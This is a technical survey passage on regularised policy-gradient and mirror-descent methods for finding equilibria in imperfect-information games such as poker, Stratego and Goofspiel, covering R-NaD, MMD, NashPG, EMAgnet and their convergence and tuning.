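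Games with several decisions have two versions of this equilibrium. One applies the formula to whole plans for the game, and the other, the *agent* QRE, applies it separately at each information state. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has three plans for the queen: bet, pass and call, or pass and fold. Extremely strong regularisation makes choices nearly even, so player 1 bets the queen about a third of the time when choosing between plans and about half the time when choosing at each decision. Deep reinforcement learning programs regularise decision by decision, so they approximate the agent QRE.

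To reach a Nash equilibrium, training has to lower α as it goes along or move the reference.

### R-NaD and DeepNash

Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), a method from DeepMind, updates the reference policy. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a loop of three steps.

First, R-NaD transforms the reward. When player 1 takes action a and player 2 takes action b, player 1 receives

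r − α log( π₁(a) / ρ₁(a) ) + α log( π₂(b) / ρ₂(b) ).

Regularisation lowers a player's reward for an action that their current policy chooses more often than the reference policy does, and raises it for an action that their policy chooses less often. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount, so the game stays zero-sum.

Next, the policies follow the *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary biology in which each action's probability changes at the rate

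π(a) · [ Q(a) − average Q of the policy ].

In ordinary matching pennies, this rule cycles forever. Under the transformed reward, it has a single fixed point. The proof of convergence uses a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that can only fall during learning. Here it is the KL divergence from the fixed point to the current policies, summed over the players.

Finally, the fixed point becomes the new reference, and the loop starts again. Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this on matching pennies with α = 0.2 and a deliberately bad reference in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. At the first fixed point, player 1 shows heads 89.6% of the time and player 2 does so 26.3% of the time. Without regularisation, player 1 would average 0.474 from tails and −0.474 from heads. Regularisation subtracts 0.929 from the payoff for tails and adds 0.022 to the payoff for heads, so both come to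 about −0.45 and player 1 has no reason to change. The first row below is their result, and the others come from solving the same equations with each new reference.

| Reference: heads for players 1 and 2 | Fixed point, player 1 | Fixed point, player 2 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 and 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.263 | 0.63 |
| 0.896 and 0.263 | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.14 |
| 0.472 and 0.386 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.02 |

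The strength α never changes in this example, yet the fixed points approach the Nash equilibrium.

With a neural network, the replicator step becomes *neural replicator dynamics* (NeuRD). The network outputs a score, or *logit*, for each action, and the program exponentiates and normalises the scores to get probabilities. With exact values, an ordinary policy gradient changes an action's logit in proportion to π(a) · A(a), while NeuRD drops the factor π(a). If an action has a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of 1, NeuRD therefore raises its logit a hundred times as much as the ordinary policy gradient does. This helps in self-play, where an action that the policy has almost abandoned can become the right one as soon as the opponent's policy changes.

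DeepNash applies R-NaD at full scale to the board game Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes. Training to an exact fixed point is impractical at this scale, so DeepNash changes the reference policy after a fixed number of learning steps and blends smoothly from one transformed reward to the next. The trained policy made occasional blunders because the network gives every action some probability. Perolat and colleagues therefore trained it further with very small probabilities set to zero, and filtered out remaining mistakes during play.

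DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's all-time ranking. It also won over 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs. Nobody can compute exploitability in Stratego, so these results are only weak evidence of how close DeepNash is to equilibrium. They do show that a regularised policy gradient can work in a very large game without search. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes Ataraxos, a later program that combines regularised self-play with search during play, as superhuman at Stratego.

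### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), the method that Sokota and colleagues introduced, has no inner loop. At every information state, the new policy is the π that maximises

E[q] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t),

where E[q] is the average action value under π and π_t is the current policy. The α term pulls towards the reference and the 1/η term keeps the update small. With a finite set of actions the maximum has an exact formula:

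π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [ π_t(a) · ρ(a)^{αη} · exp(η q(a)) ]^{1/(1 + αη)}.

In the earlier Kuhn poker example, player 1 holds the queen and faces a bet, and calling is worth −2/3 of a chip and folding −1. Suppose player 1 currently calls 20% of the time, the reference is uniform, α is 0.2 and η is 1. With two actions, the update is easiest to follow in the log-odds of calling, which start at log(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. The update adds η times the difference in value, 0.333, to get −1.053, and then divides by 1 + αη = 1.2 to get −0.878, which corresponds to a calling probability of 29.4%.

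Without the reference term, the same step would give 25.9%. With η = 0.1 instead of 1, the probability would rise only to 21.0%. If player 2 never changed, repeated updates would settle at 84% calling, the value given by the QRE formula, but without the reference term player 1 would end up calling every time.

How small the steps must be depends on α. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, show that in games with one decision per player the update converges, once it is near the solution, if

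α (α + 2/η) > ‖R‖² / 4,

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the payoffs and equals 2 in matching pennies. With η = 1, the policies in their matching-pennies runs converged at α = 0.5 and cycled at α = 0.3, and the formula puts the boundary at 0.41. The condition from the original MMD proof is much stricter. At α = 0.2 it allows a step size of up to 0.05, while the newer condition allows 0.42.

Sokota and colleagues ran MMD as a tabular solver on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice with four-sided dice and a 2×2 version of abrupt Dark Hex. With either a decaying regularisation strength or a moving reference, its last iterate did about as well as CFR's average policy or better, though CFR⁺, an improved version of CFR, did best. In Leduc poker, MMD reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while F-FoReL, a forerunner of R-NaD, needed about 200,000.

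In the deep-learning test, on 3×3 abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, MMD did clearly better than PPO and NFSP against trained exploiters. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers tuned MMD's regularisation strength and step size but left the other two methods at their default settings.

### The match with PPO

MMD began as a modification of PPO in that test, and the two have a lot in common:

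| Purpose | MMD | PPO with an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the expected return | E[q] | Advantage times probability ratio |
| Keep the policy random enough | −α KL(π, ρ) | Entropy bonus with coefficient α |
| Limit the size of the update | −(1/η) KL(π, π_t) | Clipping the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε |

With a uniform reference, the two entries in the middle row are the same term written in two ways. Rudolph and colleagues find the same three parts in other general-purpose methods, including PPO's predecessor TRPO and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a PPO variant that trains the policy and critic in separate phases. If MMD does well because of these parts, the other methods should do well too.

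This led them to the *policy gradient hypothesis* that, with proper tuning, such methods do at least as well as deep methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. They tested it with 7,000 training runs.

Rudolph and colleagues suspect that PPO did so badly in earlier papers because it was poorly tuned. Researchers expected PPO to fail, so they had little reason to look hard for good settings. Many also tuned on head-to-head results, which are a confusing signal because they are intransitive. A search over the weak entropy bonuses used in single-player tasks would also have missed the settings that suited MMD. The default settings in the first MMD experiment fit this explanation.

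The other possibility is that the third row matters. MMD uses the reverse KL divergence, KL(π, π_t), which weights changes by the new policy's probabilities. TRPO and one version of PPO use the forward divergence, KL(π_t, π), which weights them by the old policy's. Suppose the old policy calls 2% of the time and the new one 50%. The reverse divergence is 1.27 and the forward one 0.60, so MMD penalises reviving a rare action more heavily. For a change from 50% to 2%, the two values swap, and the forward divergence gives the larger penalty. Clipping is cruder than either, since it doesn't strictly limit the change.

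Rudolph and colleagues accept that the choice matters in tabular solvers, which need high precision, but doubt that it matters much with neural networks. Some implementations are also nearly identical. Holeček and Lisý, for example, run MMD with a uniform reference and PPO-style clipping in place of the third term, which is very close to PPO with a strong entropy bonus.

One weakness of the hypothesis is the condition "with proper tuning", because a supporter can always blame the settings when PPO fails. A test is convincing only if every method gets the same tuning budget, fixed in advance.

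### What the proofs cover

The convergence proof for MMD covers games with one decision per player, and sequential games if the policy is in sequence form. Deep learning agents instead update action probabilities at each information state. Sokota and colleagues had no convergence guarantee for this version of MMD, but it converged to the agent QRE in all four of their small games.

Policy gradients run into difficulty because the return is linear in the sequence-form numbers but not in the action probabilities. In Kuhn poker, the probability that player 1 passes and then calls is the product of the probabilities of those two actions. The gradient for the calling decision is therefore proportional to the probability of passing. If player 1 always bets the queen, the gradient for calling with it is zero, so nothing corrects that decision, however bad it is.

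The values also differ, because CFR and the older proofs use counterfactual values, which include reach weights. Ordinary action values are easy to estimate from sampled games, but they omit these weights, which the proofs use to account for how much each information state matters.

*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first convergence proof for a policy-gradient method that learns from sampled games. The method needs some forced exploration and learning rates that increase with depth, so that early decisions change slowly while later ones adapt. Its regulariser weights the penalty at each information state by the probability that both players reach it. The guarantee is for the best iterate, meaning that at least one policy during training is close to the regularised equilibrium. In a small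 game a researcher can find that policy by scoring every checkpoint exactly, but in Stratego there is no way to identify it.

*Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina, 2025) extended this to the last iterate, and the number of games played grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision required. In its method, the players take turns to update, and one learns faster than the other. To explore, each player sometimes starts a game by picking one of their own information states at random, then plays the actions that lead to it. Ordinary PPO self-play does none of this. Its entropy bonus also differs slightly, because it doesn't credit an early action for leading to a decision where the policy will be random.

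Learning from sampled rewards alone is slow in theory. *Learning Imperfect Information Extensive-form Games with Last-iterate Convergence under Bandit Feedback* (2025) proves that the last-iterate error shrinks like k^(−1/8) after k games, so halving it takes about 256 times as many games. Trained agents do far better in practice. R-NaD, which uses a moving reference, has a convergence proof for its sequence of fixed points, but Holeček and Lisý know of none for MMD with a moving reference or a decaying regularisation strength. None of these results covers neural networks.

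### Last-iterate convergence without regularisation

Other researchers want to remove the regularisation altogether, since the strength and the schedule for changing it are extra settings to tune.

Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, replace the replicator dynamics with the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics, an older rule that converges in zero-sum games without help. Write g(a) for the amount by which action a beats the current policy, or zero if it does worse. Each probability then changes at the rate

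g(a) − π(a) · (sum of g over all actions).

If both players always show rock in rock-paper-scissors, paper has g = 1 and the other signs have g = 0, so paper gains probability immediately. Under the replicator dynamics, paper's rate of growth is multiplied by its current probability, which is zero, so both players keep showing rock.

BNN's weak point is its sensitivity to noise in the advantage estimates. Suppose an action is as good as the policy, but its estimated advantage is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Cutting off the negative values leaves an average g of 1/2, so the action's probability grows even though its true advantage is zero. Zhang and Stella prove that the policies settle in a region around equilibrium whose size depends on the noise. This could be a problem in poker, where payoffs are very noisy. Their method beat regularised replicator dynamics on a rock-paper-scissors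 game with changing payoffs, where the lack of a reference should help most. They also have a neural version for sequential games that uses counterfactual weights.

*Optimistic* methods count the most recent payoff twice, as a forecast of the next one. This damps the rotation, but for the standard version, optimistic multiplicative weights, the last iterate can take arbitrarily long to get close to equilibrium. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, found a neat way around this. Each player runs the optimistic method internally but actually plays the running average of its policies, so the last policy played is the average. The internal method needs the payoffs against the opponent's latest internal policy, which nobody plays. Because payoffs are linear, a player can recover them as

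t · u_t − (t − 1) · u_{t−1},

where u_t is the vector of payoffs against the opponent's average after t rounds.

With exact payoffs, the error shrinks like (log d)/T after T rounds, where d is the number of actions. This is faster than the T^(−1/4) rate proven for steadily decaying regularisation. But the formula multiplies any error in u_t by t, so at round 1,000 a small sampling error becomes a thousand times larger. When players see only sampled rewards, the guaranteed rate slows to T^(−1/5). The method also plays an average policy, which is hard to compute with neural networks. For now, these methods compete with regularisation mainly in theory and on small matrix games.

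### Noisy advantages at a mixed equilibrium

Regularised policy gradients have another problem, which has nothing to do with cycling. PPO usually estimates advantages with *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE). At each step it computes how much better things went than the critic predicted,

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where V is the critic's value of a state. It then adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

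δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

The weight λ is usually about 0.95. In a single-player task, the policy becomes nearly deterministic as it improves, and a good critic then keeps the later temporal-difference errors small. Fan and Farina (2026) point out in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that this doesn't happen at a mixed equilibrium.

Matching pennies can be treated as two moves, with player 1 going first and player 2 unable to see the coin. Suppose both players are at equilibrium and the critic is perfect and sees both coins, which is allowed during training. If player 1 shows heads, the true advantage is 0, because heads and tails are equally good. The critic's value is 0 before and after the move, so the first δ is 0. Player 2 then shows heads or tails with equal probability, so the last δ is +1 or −1. With λ = 1, the GAE estimate of player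 1's advantage is therefore +1 or −1 instead of 0. Training the critic further can't help, because it already has no error.

If player 2 could see the coin, they would always show tails, the critic would predict the loss exactly, and there would be no noise. In longer games with hidden information, every later random decision adds noise. Setting λ to 0 would remove this noise, but the estimate would then depend entirely on the critic's value of the next state, which is mostly wrong early in training.

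Fan and Farina's solution is a critic that predicts Q(s, a), the value of each action in each state. V(s) is then the average of Q over the policy's actions. Their estimator, *Q-boosting*, is

The advantage estimate is Â_t = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) + δ⁺_t + λ δ⁺_{t+1} + λ² δ⁺_{t+2} + …, where δ⁺_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t).

In matching pennies, the critic correctly values player 2's heads at +1 for player 1 and player 2's tails at −1. Whichever side player 2 shows, the last δ⁺ is 0 and the estimate is exactly 0.

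Fan and Farina prove that with λ = 1 the estimator gives the correct policy gradient on average, whatever the critic's errors, and that a sufficiently accurate Q critic gives a smaller error than GAE with a perfect V critic. In matching pennies, with payoffs of +1 and −1, it is enough for every Q value to be within 1/4 of the truth, which is a fairly loose requirement.

Variance-Reduced Policy Optimization (VRPO) is PPO with this estimator and a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. Fan and Farina compared it with MMD, PPG and two versions of PPO, one of which has a critic that also receives hidden information. They trained each method for 2,000 iterations of 2,048 games, with five seeds, on abrupt Dark Hex, abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and two-dice Liar's Dice. VRPO's exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of every baseline in all three games, and it used about 5% more computation.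 In a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em against Slumbot, a strong poker program, VRPO won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which Fan and Farina don't call a decisive win.

VRPO's exploitability gains look real, but it is less clear how much of them comes from the estimator, because VRPO's critic also trains on games from the last 64 iterations, while standard PPO uses only the newest batch. The baselines used the same general optimisation settings as VRPO and default values for their method-specific settings. Fan and Farina report that these baselines did better than in Rudolph and colleagues' experiments. They are respectable baselines, but the settings were not searched equally for each method.

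Exploitability figures from the two papers also may not be directly comparable. Fan and Farina count 52.4 million information states in two-dice Liar's Dice, while Rudolph and colleagues count 15.7 million, which suggests that the two programs encode the dice differently. A cleaner test of Q-boosting would give PPO with GAE the same stored games and access to hidden information, so that only the advantage estimate differs.

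## Setting and decaying regularisation

Pulling a policy strongly towards a fixed reference moves the solution away from the Nash equilibrium, but a weak pull may not stop the policy from cycling. Researchers therefore either lower the regularisation strength α during training or keep it high and move the reference.

### The error that a fixed pull leaves

Suppose player 1 wins two points if both players choose their first action, wins one point if both choose their second, and loses one point if they choose differently. Let p and q be the two players' probabilities of choosing the first action. Player 1's first action earns 3q − 1 and the second earns 1 − 2q, which are equal when q = 0.4. The same calculation for player 2 gives p = 0.4, and the value of the game is 0.2.

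With a uniform reference, the quantal response formula sets each player's log-odds to the difference between the two actions' payoffs divided by α:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = (5q − 2) / α, log( q / (1 − q) ) = (2 − 5p) / α.

For α = 0.2 the solution is p = 0.4184 and q = 0.3868. Substituting these values gives about −0.33 on both sides of the first equation and about −0.46 on both sides of the second. Against this q, player 1's best response is the second action, which earns 1 − 2 × 0.3868 = 0.226. Against this p, player 2's best response limits player 1 to 1 − 2 × 0.4184 = 0.163. Exploitability is half the difference between these two payoffs, 0.032.

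When α is small, both log-odds stay close to their equilibrium value, log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and the equations give p ≈ 0.4 + 0.081α and q ≈ 0.4 − 0.081α. Exploitability in this game is p − q, so it is roughly proportional to α, at about 0.16α. At α = 0.02, p = 0.4016, q = 0.3984 and exploitability is 0.003.

Only the ratio of the payoffs to α appears in these equations, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving α. This makes it hard to transfer a value of α between games. Yu and colleagues use 0.2 in both Kuhn and Leduc poker, but they divide Leduc payoffs by 20. If nothing else rescales the payoffs, their 0.2 in Leduc is equivalent to 4 with payoffs in chips. Many PPO programs also divide the advantages by their standard deviation in each batch, as Holeček and Lisý do when they run MMD. A coefficient of 0.2 then means 0.2 standard deviations, and its strength relative to the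 payoffs changes with the spread of the advantages.

The error is easiest to see when the equilibrium is deterministic. Under the formula, when α is 0.2, an action that earns half a point less than the best one still gets e^(−0.5/0.2) = 8% as much probability. Holeček and Lisý tested this on three-card Goofspiel, where neither player needs to randomise at equilibrium. They trained two policies inside their learned model of the game, both with a regularisation strength of 0.2. R-NaD, which moves its reference, converged to the deterministic equilibrium. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, had a constant entropy bonus and kept spreading probability over all the cards. The methods also differ in their update rule, but no update rule could have reached a deterministic policy while the objective included that bonus.

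### Why a weak pull becomes unstable

A simplified model shows what goes wrong when α gets small. Two players choose numbers instead of probabilities. Player 1 chooses x, player 2 chooses y, and player 2 pays player 1 the amount L·x·y, where L sets the size of the payoffs. Regularisation subtracts αx²/2 from player 1's return and αy²/2 from player 2's. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, which is also the reference, so the model has no bias yet. Both players update simultaneously with step size η:

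x ← x + η(Ly − αx), y ← y − η(Lx + αy).

When the two new values are squared and added, the cross terms cancel, so each step multiplies the squared distance x² + y² by (1 − ηα)² + η²L². This factor is below 1 only if

η < 2α / (α² + L²).

The matching-pennies runs in the previous section, with L = 4 and step size η = 0.125, follow this rule. The limit on η is 0.172 for the stronger penalty (α = 1.6) and 0.096 for the weaker one (α = 0.8), so the players converged only with the stronger penalty.

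Real training estimates its gradients from sampled games, which adds noise. If one sample has variance σ² and the program averages B of them, each update adds noise with variance η²σ²/B to each player's number. The regularisation keeps shrinking the accumulated noise, and the variance settles where the two effects balance:

variance = ησ² / ( B [2α − η(α² + L²)] ).

As α falls towards the stability limit, the bracket approaches zero and the variance grows without bound. The table shows the variance for L = 1, in units of σ²/B, for a fixed step size and for two ways of lowering the step size along with α. All three columns start from the same setting.

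| α | η fixed at 0.05 | η = α/4 | η = 1.25α² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.067 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.032 |
| 0.03 | 5.0 | 0.14 | 0.019 |
| 0.026 | 25 | 0.14 | 0.017 |
| 0.025 | no limit | 0.14 | 0.016 |

A larger batch divides every entry by the same factor. At α = 0.03 and a fixed step size, a batch 35 times as large brings the noise back to its level at α = 0.2. At α = 0.025 no batch is large enough, because the players spiral outwards even with exact gradients.

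Lowering the step size η in proportion to α keeps the noise constant, and lowering it faster than α reduces the noise, but both slow convergence. At α = 0.2 and η = 0.05, the squared distance from the solution halves every 40 updates. At α = 0.025, halving takes about 2,500 updates with η = α/4 and about 18,000 with η = 1.25α². A run that lowers α and η too quickly will be stable but will stop making progress long before it reaches equilibrium.

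The original MMD proof requires α ≥ ηL², which is about twice the model's limit. With η = 0.05, α must be at least 0.05 under this condition, while the model becomes unstable only when α falls to 0.025. It is still sensible to stop decaying α at 0.05, because the noise there is already seven times its level at α = 0.2.

### Strength and linear decay in Kuhn and Leduc poker

Yu and colleagues trained MMD, R-NaD and their own method, NashPG, on Kuhn and Leduc poker with a range of regularisation strengths α. For all three methods, final exploitability was roughly U-shaped in α. Setting α = 0.2 did well for every method in both games, and they used it in all their later experiments.

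The simplified model produces the same curve when the reference is not the equilibrium. If the reference is x = y = 1, the regularised solution has an average squared error of α²/(α² + L²) per player. This error grows as α increases, while the noise shrinks. With L = 1, η = 0.05 and σ²/B = 0.01, the sum of the two is smallest at α ≈ 0.07. With a batch four times as large, the best α falls to about 0.05. The best constant strength therefore depends on the batch size and the step size as well as on the game, so it is better to tune α after fixing the other two.

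A regularisation strength that works in two poker games can fail in other games. Holeček and Lisý ran REINFORCE on rock-paper-scissors with a table instead of a network and started it exactly at the equilibrium. The policy moved away from equilibrium with an entropy bonus of 0.0003, which is typical of single-player tasks, and did so more slowly with a bonus of 0.2.

One way to try to avoid the trade-off is to start with strong regularisation and weaken it during training. Yu and colleagues tested this on Kuhn poker by lowering α linearly from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001, with four runs per setting. Exploitability fell steadily at first, then rose as α became small, and training eventually diverged in every setting. Lowering the learning rate to zero at the same time slowed training but didn't prevent the divergence. They call this kind of decay "inherently unstable" when gradients come from sampled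 games, although they say careful tuning may help.

The runs without learning-rate decay behaved much as the model predicts. When α decays linearly from 0.2 to 0.001, it reaches 0.025 after 88% of training. With a step size of 0.05, a run of the model would therefore improve for most of training and get much worse near the end.

The runs that lowered both the learning rate and α are harder to explain. The two fell almost in proportion, so the model predicts constant noise and no divergence. One possible reason is that the optimiser, AdamW, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the weights can keep moving when the gradient is mostly noise. Another is that a player who almost stops using an action gives the opponent little practice against it. The opponent's replies to that action can then drift, and exploitability still counts them in full. The published curves are not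 enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Tuned decay

Maidment and colleagues got much better results from decay on the same game. They used PPO with an entropy bonus as the baseline for their own method, EMAgnet, and gave it two kinds of schedule. The linear version could lower the entropy bonus and the learning rate in a straight line. The power-law version multiplied each of them by

(1 + ρC)^(−k),

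where ρ is the fraction of training completed and C and k are settings, with separate values for the bonus and the learning rate.

They tried 700 configurations of each method, with three seeds per configuration, using Bayesian optimisation, which picks new configurations based on earlier results, to minimise final exploitability. The search ranges were very wide, from 0.0001 to 32 for the entropy coefficient, 10⁻⁷ to 0.01 for the learning rate, and 0.0001 to 0.4 for the PPO clipping range. The search also covered the weight λ in advantage estimation and the weight of the critic's loss. They then ran the best configuration of each method with 24 seeds.

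On Kuhn poker, the linear version finished with an exploitability of 0.026 and the power-law version with 0.022. Neither diverged, which seems to contradict Yu and colleagues' result.

The two findings are compatible. Yu and colleagues tested four decay settings with one set of PPO hyperparameters, which they had not tuned for decay. Maidment and colleagues picked the best of 700 configurations by final exploitability, which excludes configurations that diverge. The experiments suggest that decay is stable for a range of hyperparameters, but that default settings can easily fall outside it. They don't show how large that range is, because Maidment and colleagues report only the best configurations.

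They also don't show that the decay helped. In the linear version, the search could switch decay off for either quantity. In the power-law version, the mildest schedule allowed (C = 1, k = 0.1) lowers a quantity by only 7% over the whole run. The winning configurations may therefore have kept an almost constant, fairly small entropy bonus. A cleaner test would be to rerun the winning configurations without decay and with everything else unchanged.

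### Whether the shape of the schedule matters

A power law lowers α quickly at first and then very slowly. The table compares a linear decay from 0.2 to 0.001 with a power law that starts at 0.2 and has C = 100 and k = 1.

| Training completed | Linear α | Power-law α |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1% | 0.198 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.101 | 0.0039 |
| 90% | 0.021 | 0.0022 |
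| 100% | 0.001 | 0.0020 |

In the last tenth of training, the linear schedule reduces α by a factor of 21, while the power-law schedule reduces it by about 10%. Players take longest to solve a weakly regularised game, so the linear schedule makes its largest relative changes when the players are slowest to adapt. The power-law schedule keeps α near its final value for most of the run. However, because it reaches weak regularisation early, training is unstable for longer if the step size is too large.

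The simplified model gives a rough guide to the exponents. If the regularisation α falls like t^(−a) and the learning rate η like t^(−b) after t updates, the noise shrinks only if b is larger than a. The players can move far enough to reach the solution only if a + b is at most 1. The best balance between bias and noise is a = 1/4 and b = 3/4, so the learning rate should fall much faster than the regularisation. The error then shrinks only like t^(−1/4), so getting ten times closer to equilibrium takes 10,000 times as many updates.

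Power-law schedules come from Ataraxos, the Stratego program. According to Maidment and colleagues, its schedules keep the policy from becoming deterministic too early while still allowing strong convergence late in training. The Ataraxos team called these specific schedules critical for smooth training.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) ran a small test of that claim in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which players expand across a grid and see only the area around their own territory. Their agent, trained with PPO and an entropy bonus, came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings on the game's public ladder. They compared three training runs. The first used power-law decay for both the learning rate and the entropy bonus, and each of the other two switched one of these to linear decay. All three reached similar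 playing strength in a tournament between their checkpoints. They suspect that the range of a schedule matters more than its shape, and found it safe to lower the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

This is weak evidence, as Straka and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each schedule once and never decayed both quantities linearly in the same run, and tournament results can hide differences in exploitability. But Straka and colleagues lowered their learning rate only fivefold, while Yu and colleagues lowered theirs to zero and α by a factor of 200 or 400. The different outcomes fit the idea that the end point matters most. A researcher who can do only a few tuning runs should therefore try different initial and final values before trying different curves.

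### Resetting the reference: NashPG

The other approach, which R-NaD uses, keeps α high and improves the reference. In the 2×2 game above, taking the solution for α = 0.2 as the new reference and keeping α at 0.2 gives (0.398, 0.397), which cuts exploitability from 0.032 to 0.006. Updating the reference again in the same way cuts it to 0.001, compared with 0.003 for a fixed uniform reference at α = 0.02.

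R-NaD adds its regularisation to the reward, while NashPG puts it directly in the policy objective, so that ordinary PPO can do the training. Each player maximises

expected return − α · average KL(π, ρ),

where the average runs over the information states that come up in self-play. Training goes as follows:

1. Copy the current policy network and use the frozen copy as the reference ρ.
2. Play games with the current policies and update them with PPO plus the KL penalty, K times.
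3. Replace ρ with a copy of the current policy and return to step 2.

Yu and colleagues used 10,000 updates per round and 25 rounds in most games, and 2,500 updates and 20 rounds in Kuhn poker. Their code differs from ordinary PPO self-play by about 20 lines. A run stores only two sets of weights, the current ones and the reference.

Yu and colleagues prove that if each round of NashPG solved its regularised game exactly, the divergence from a Nash equilibrium would shrink in every round until the policies reached one. The proof covers equilibria in which every strategy has positive probability, and it treats each player as mixing over complete plans for the game. It does not cover Kuhn poker, because the first player never opens by betting the queen in any of that game's equilibria. In practice, NashPG stops each round after a fixed number of updates and penalises each decision separately,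 and Yu and colleagues state that it has no formal guarantee.

In the simplified model, very strong regularisation slows convergence but does not make the solution inaccurate. Each exactly solved round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by α/√(α² + L²). With L = 1, getting a hundred times closer takes 3 rounds at α = 0.2, 14 rounds at α = 1 and 235 rounds at α = 5. With a budget of 25 rounds, α = 5 would leave about 61% of the starting distance. Yu and colleagues saw a similar slowdown on the right-hand side of their U-shaped curves, where strong regularisation left NashPG and R-NaD stable but slow, but moved MMD's solution itself away from equilibrium.

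Kubicek and colleagues prove a related bound for a fixed reference. If the reference has exploitability ε and M is the size of the payoffs, the solution of the regularised game has exploitability of at most

ε + M √(4ε/α).

The bound is very loose. For the 2×2 game with a uniform reference, where M is 2 and ε is 0.25, the bound is about 4.7, while the actual exploitability is 0.032. But at any fixed α, the bound shrinks to zero as the reference improves, which is why a better reference can substitute for weaker regularisation.

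Resetting the reference too often brings back the cycling problem. If the reference is always the latest policy, the penalty only slows each update and no longer pulls the players back from a cycle. K therefore has to be large enough for each round to get reasonably close to its solution.

NashPG usually finished with lower exploitability than MMD, though the two were about level on Kuhn poker. MMD had a fixed uniform reference and no decay, so part of its disadvantage is the bias from constant regularisation towards uniform. The comparison shows that resetting the reference beats leaving it at uniform, but not that it beats well-tuned decay, which Yu and colleagues left out after the divergence on Kuhn poker.

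### A reference that follows the policy: EMAgnet

The reference can also follow the policy continuously instead of jumping at intervals. In the tabular form from the original MMD work, the new reference at each information state is a weighted geometric average of the old reference and the current policy. Yu and colleagues dismiss this for large games because it requires blending two policies at every information state.

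EMAgnet gets around the problem by averaging the network's weights instead. After each pass over the data, it updates the reference weights by

θ_ref ← (1 − τ) θ_ref + τ θ,

where θ are the current weights and τ is a small number. This is an *exponential moving average*, whose memory covers roughly the last 1/τ updates. As with any average of weights, the result isn't the average of the past policies. The approximation is more reasonable here than for unrelated networks, since the weights all come from nearby points in one run, but nothing guarantees it.

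EMAgnet's penalty is KL(ρ, π), the reverse of NashPG's. If the reference chooses an action 10% of the time and the policy drops it completely, NashPG's penalty would be 0.105 and EMAgnet's would be infinite, so the policy can't drop an action before the averaged reference does. Once the policy has avoided a bad action for long enough, the reference drops it too, and the penalty no longer pulls the policy towards it.

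Maidment and colleagues tested this on three small games (rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, four-card Goofspiel and Kuhn poker) and on the forfeit and navigation versions of each. EMAgnet got the same budget of 700 configurations as the two baselines. For EMAgnet, they searched over a penalty weight between 0.01 and 32, τ between 0.00001 and 0.1, and a small extra entropy bonus of up to 0.1. The table gives mean exploitability over 24 seeds, with EMAgnet's final policy and its averaged reference policy in the last two columns.

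| Game | Uniform, linear | Uniform, power law | EMAgnet, final policy | EMAgnet, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Forfeit rock-paper-scissors | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Forfeit Goofspiel | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Forfeit Kuhn poker | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
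| Navigation rock-paper-scissors | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Navigation Goofspiel | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Navigation Kuhn poker | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

EMAgnet roughly halved exploitability on Kuhn poker, where the 95% intervals were ±0.002 to ±0.004. It had no advantage in biased rock-paper-scissors, where no method got exploitability below 0.24 even though the game has a single decision. The most informative comparison is the forfeit version of that game, which only adds one bad action. There, EMAgnet's reference policy scored 0.201, against 0.338 for the better baseline.

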